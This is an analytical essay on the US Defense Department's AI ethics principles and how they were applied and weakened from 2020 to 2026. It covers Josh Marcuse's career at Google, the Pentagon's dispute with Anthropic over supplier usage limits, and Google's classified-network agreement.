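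Shanahan answered that the principles were deliberately broad. He said in Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles* that technology changes and the Department did not want to "put handcuffs on" itself. Detailed guidance would follow and might mean rewriting Directive 3000.09.

This is a reasonable defence of leaving out technical detail, which goes out of date, but a weaker defence of setting no firm limits. In August 2019, two scholars associated with the Air Force proposed an AI-based system for nuclear command, modelled on Russia's "dead hand". The Defense Innovation Board records in a footnote that Work and Shanahan both publicly opposed deploying such a system. Neither version of the principles bans it, although a ban would not have become outdated with the next generation of software and Shanahan already agreed with one in substance.

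The charge of ethics-washing is harder to settle because it depends partly on motive. The Board wrote that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities", and Esper announced them with a call to "accelerate the adoption of AI". Both statements give Suchman some support. Shanahan said the Department would have written the principles "regardless of the angst in the tech industry". He also thought Maven might have had "a different outcome" if it had started with such principles and been open about its aims. That may be true of engineers who distrusted the secrecy, but it is unlikely to be true of those who signed the letter against building warfare technology, because a targeting system can satisfy all five principles.

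Enforcement was another weak point. Officials promised that the Department would not field systems that failed to meet the principles, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). But they admitted that they still had to work out what responsible AI meant and who would be held responsible, and until they did, the promise meant little. Shanahan proposed only asking contractors, in "non-obligatory language", how they planned to follow the principles, and said he was "not suggesting enforcement at the beginning".

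Arms control advocates had wanted stronger restrictions. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, was more generous than Suchman and thought the principles "could go a long way" towards reducing the risks if the Department fully carried them out. But he noted that only the governable principle deals with autonomous systems that act in unintended and possibly lethal ways. He also contrasted the slow start on implementation with a budget request of $800 million for the JAIC and Project Maven. The Department's rewording adds to the case for binding limits. Its lawyers removed "outcomes" within four months of the Board's vote, and another secretary could remove more, whereas no single government can amend a treaty.

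Board members and officials replied in two ways. *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019) reported McQuade's argument in October that the principles would give "clarity to the public" about how the Department should use AI. Shanahan said he did not believe that China and Russia were having such a conversation. If he was right, a treaty would be hard to get, and the United States might bind itself while its rivals did not. That is a reason not to rely on a treaty alone, but it does not explain why the Department could not set firmer limits for itself, as it already does when it follows the Law of War against enemies who break it.

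Brookings saw common ground between the Department and its critics, since the Department wants reliable weapons and the critics want to prevent weapons that run out of control. The two sides do agree on that, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also opposes fully autonomous weapons that work as intended.

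## Marcuse at Google and the principles in use, 2020 to 2026

Marcuse left the Pentagon for Google in the spring of 2020, within months of Esper adopting the principles. His first post was head of strategy and innovation for the company's global public sector business, according to Defense One's *Defense Innovation Board Director Moves to Google*. The job involved sales to the Pentagon, other national security agencies, state and local governments, and other countries.

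Google had pulled out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's planned cloud contract, after the Maven protest, but in November 2019 Kent Walker, a Google vice president, said the company was eager for defence work that fitted its published AI principles. Marcuse told Defense One that the Pentagon had changed too, with "a healthy embrace of the tech sector" over the previous two years. He said that in his last job he had cared about "building the bridge between Washington and Silicon Valley", and that collaboration between the two helped citizens get the government they deserve and protected democratic values.

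The usual objection to such moves is that an official who hopes to work for a supplier may favour it, and that a former official can sell it his contacts. It has some force here, because the Board's advice had influenced both JEDI and the JAIC, and Google sold cloud computing and AI. But Marcuse had no vote on that advice, the Board awarded no contracts, and nobody has shown that he favoured Google.

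His remark about a bridge answers only part of the objection. A government that buys software badly benefits from people who have worked on both sides. But the objection is about whose interests such a person serves when the two sides disagree, for instance over the price of a contract or who decides what a model may do.

His later posts are harder to date. CSIS, the think tank where he is a senior associate, lists him in an undated biography as director of strategic initiatives and lead for responsible AI at Google Public Sector. Google launched that subsidiary in 2022, so he cannot have held either post before then. By mid-2026 he was the subsidiary's director of defence strategy, according to *GenAI.mil*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. CSIS also lists him as an adviser to several defence start-ups and investment firms.

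### Carrying out the principles, 2020 to 2025

The JAIC was responsible for coordinating the Pentagon's use of the principles. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed them in a memorandum and set six priority areas for what the Department calls "Responsible AI". The JAIC closed in 2022 and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over its work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, gives this history.

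In June 2022 Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across the Department. The tasks included developing tools and procedures for applying the principles at every stage of a system's life. The CDAO would write guidance, and the services and agencies would carry it out with their own people and money. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* explains that a plan was necessary because the five principles "are not sufficient" to guide everything from development to purchasing and operations, and that officials first needed standard definitions of the terms.

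Shanahan had said in 2020 that the Department might have to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and it did so in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's announcement, the new version kept the requirement of human judgment over autonomous weapons. It also required the use of AI in such weapons to be consistent with the five principles, which were now included in a directive as well as in Esper's memorandum.

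In December 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, still promised on its *Responsible AI* page that the Department would not develop or deploy AI that did not align with the principles. But by February 2026 the division responsible for overseeing the work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to GAO findings (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials also told the GAO's auditors that weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Department's guidelines, NPR reported (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the auditors surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

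The GAO recommended that the CDAO decide who does what in its forum for resolving Responsible AI issues, and how often the forum should meet. These are very basic things to leave unsettled four years after the Pathway. But the Department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so it has at least the beginnings of the inventory that the Future of Life Institute asked the Board for in 2019.

### Whether the principles are still in force

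The principles are formally still in effect. No published order of 2025 or 2026 appears to repeal them, and in October 2026 the GAO still described Responsible AI as the Department's way of implementing them. But the Department's leaders have given officials strong reasons to put other things first.

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January does not mention the principles. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders the Department in the strategy to become an "AI-first" force. In a section on what responsible AI means, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he says the Department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract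 for AI services.

A contract clause of this kind is compatible with the principles because it limits what a supplier can forbid, while the principles govern how the Department's own staff behave. A commander could be allowed by contract to use a model for some purpose but still have to refrain because nobody had tested it for that purpose.

Other parts of the strategy are harder to reconcile with the principles. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The reliability principle comes only from a secretary's memorandum, so the board could presumably waive much of the testing the principle requires. Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the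 strategy, which could mean rewriting the Pathway.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy did not explicitly rescind earlier policy on human control of weapons, so commanders might interpret their duties differently.

In February 2026, Emil Michael, the Department's undersecretary for research and engineering, told venture capital investors in Florida that the military still followed the principles, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026). He said that people in a hierarchical department follow policies that a secretary has approved, and concluded, "So that's not an issue."

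Michael seems to have meant that Esper's memorandum still stands and that people obey standing orders. This is weak evidence of compliance, and the GAO's findings eight months later count against it. The same people also had a newer order from a secretary to move faster. Michael made the remark while arguing that the Pentagon's safeguards must override its suppliers' safeguards. If they do, it matters a great deal whether the Pentagon's safeguards work.

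The rules on weapons may change as well. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how the Department would protect them if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Meanwhile, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. If Congress passed the bill, a secretary could no longer delete the phrase by memorandum.

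### The end of the Board

The Board that wrote the principles no longer exists as a separate body. Hegseth approved its merger with the much older Defense Science Board on 29 January 2026, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The Department gave speed and clarity as the reasons. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) contrasted the merger with cuts to the research that such a board is supposed to help the Pentagon use.

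The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board lists 18 members, with Milan Nikolich as chair. Schmidt, McQuade, Medin and Hillis are not among them. Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, chooses the subjects it studies, and since August 2025 the Pentagon's AI office has reported to him instead of directly to the deputy secretary. He therefore controls both the office that applies the principles and the agenda of the board that might review them, and he is also in charge of getting AI to the troops quickly. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board wanted a senior committee on AI ethics that answered to the deputy secretary.

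On 13 November 2026 the Department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website named only its head and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System. The first principle is about human responsibility, and outsiders can hardly check whether the Department honours it without knowing who runs its best-known AI programme, though the Department may well know internally who is responsible.

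### The dispute over suppliers' limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon argued with the AI company Anthropic over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its model. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to use them "for all lawful purposes", a spokesman said in a statement published by ClickOrlando (2026). A senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had issued only lawful orders and that the military would be responsible for using the models legally.

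Michael's best argument was practical. He described an AI agent that stops in the middle of an operation because of a safeguard its maker built in, and said, "That's a risk I cannot take." His side also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a software company. The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that the law may permit things that a new technology has made far more dangerous, and that the Department can loosen its own rules at will. Its rewording of the Board's principles and its 2026 strategy both make that concern reasonable.

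The five principles complicate the Pentagon's position because, in adopting them, the Department accepted that it should meet some standards the law does not impose, especially outside combat. The two sides could therefore agree that obeying the law is not always enough and still disagree about who should set the additional limits.

In March the Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the move, according to *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026). NSPM-11 later called for contract terms restricting suppliers' ability to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Such terms are compatible with the governable principle, which requires a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but they leave the decision to deactivate it with the government.

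### Google's return to military AI

Google had by then given up most of the limits it adopted after Maven. In 2025 it deleted from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. That July it announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform*. In December its Gemini model became the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving generative AI to three million staff. Google Cloud (2025) presented Gemini's role as unclassified office work, such as summarising handbooks and speeding up contracts, though one of its examples was risk assessments for operational planning.

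Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems by February 2026. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google confirmed the agreement but did not publish it, and the terms given here come from Urwin's summary of a report in The Information. They include limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google cannot veto a use and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

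OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokeswoman said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may sincerely hold that view and still have signed a contract that gives the company no way to enforce it.

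More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. A similar protest had ended the company's part in Maven in 2018, but this time the agreement went ahead. In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable" and saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). A month later Google appointed a field CTO for AI and defence, whose job includes connecting DeepMind's research with military uses (Jamison, 2026, *Google Names Amina Al Sherif Field CTO for AI & Defense*).

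### What Marcuse has said since 2020

As a Google employee, Marcuse has spoken in public mostly about innovation in government. For example, he discussed technology, purchasing and management in an episode of MITRE's *Building Trust in Government Podcast*. His fullest recent remarks on military AI are in the AFCEA article of mid-2026. The article is sponsored content about GenAI.mil that quotes two Google employees and ends with a link to Google's website, so it is best read as advertising. The quotations are still his own words and show how he presents the technology to military readers.

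Marcuse argued that AI takes over work that is "time consuming, repetitive, boring, difficult, maybe morale reducing" and gives people time for what they do best, which he listed as "judgment, reasoning, intuition, empathy, creativity". His colleague Jonathan Hudgins, an Air Force reservist, estimated that paperwork had taken up two to three hours of his working day as an officer. Software that reliably halved that time would be a real benefit, and few of the people who protested in 2018 would object to it. The article reports that 1.3 million people had used the software and entered 77 million prompts by June, but not how much time they saved or what they did with it.

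Marcuse also said that AI lets people do things they "would not be able to do without the tools". His example was combining satellite images, maps and intercepted signals to find "a pilot floating in the ocean". This is a much bigger claim than saving time on paperwork, and using AI this way makes human judgment harder to exercise. An officer can read and correct a draft memo, but she cannot repeat a search through millions of signals, so she has to trust the result or find another way to check it. A rescue crew can easily check for a missing pilot by going to look. If the same methods identified a person to attack, a mistake might come to light only after the attack. Herb Lin had warned the Board about such excessive trust in computers in 2019, and Marcuse does not address it in the article.

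The third subject was AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Marcuse called interaction between agents an emerging security problem. Different commands will build agents that eventually have to work together, and the article paraphrases him as saying this requires protocols and "steerability toward human intent". In 2019 the Board wrote about a related worry, that automated systems from rival countries could react to one another. Steerability is a sensible goal, but two commands may want different things from their agents, and an agent that follows its user perfectly will also follow a bad order. Hudgins said the uses he saw were generally low risk and administrative, with people still reviewing the output.

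As in 2018, Marcuse talks about outperforming an adversary and saving lives, and he wants the Pentagon to adopt technology faster. He told AFCEA that the delay between a model's commercial release and its arrival at the Pentagon had shrunk from months to weeks and then to nothing. He had complained about such delays in 2018, so he has largely got what he wanted on this point. Hegseth's strategy also rests on a version of Marcuse's old argument that delay has its own risks.

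His emphasis on freeing people for judgment and his concern with steering agents are newer. In 2018 he spoke of weapon systems, but in 2026 he spoke mainly of office work, search and rescue, and coordination. The change may simply reflect what GenAI.mil does, but it also leaves out the uses people object to most.

Marcuse does not appear to have commented publicly on Google's removal of its weapons pledge, the terms of its classified agreement or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. As an employee, he may have little freedom to do so, and his silence is not evidence that he agrees with the company. The agreement is directly relevant to his 2018 appeal to engineers to help make military AI safe, and to the protesters' warning that a supplier loses control after delivery. Under the reported terms, Google's engineers can still test a model and warn about its failures, but the company has agreed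 to change safety filters at the Pentagon's request.
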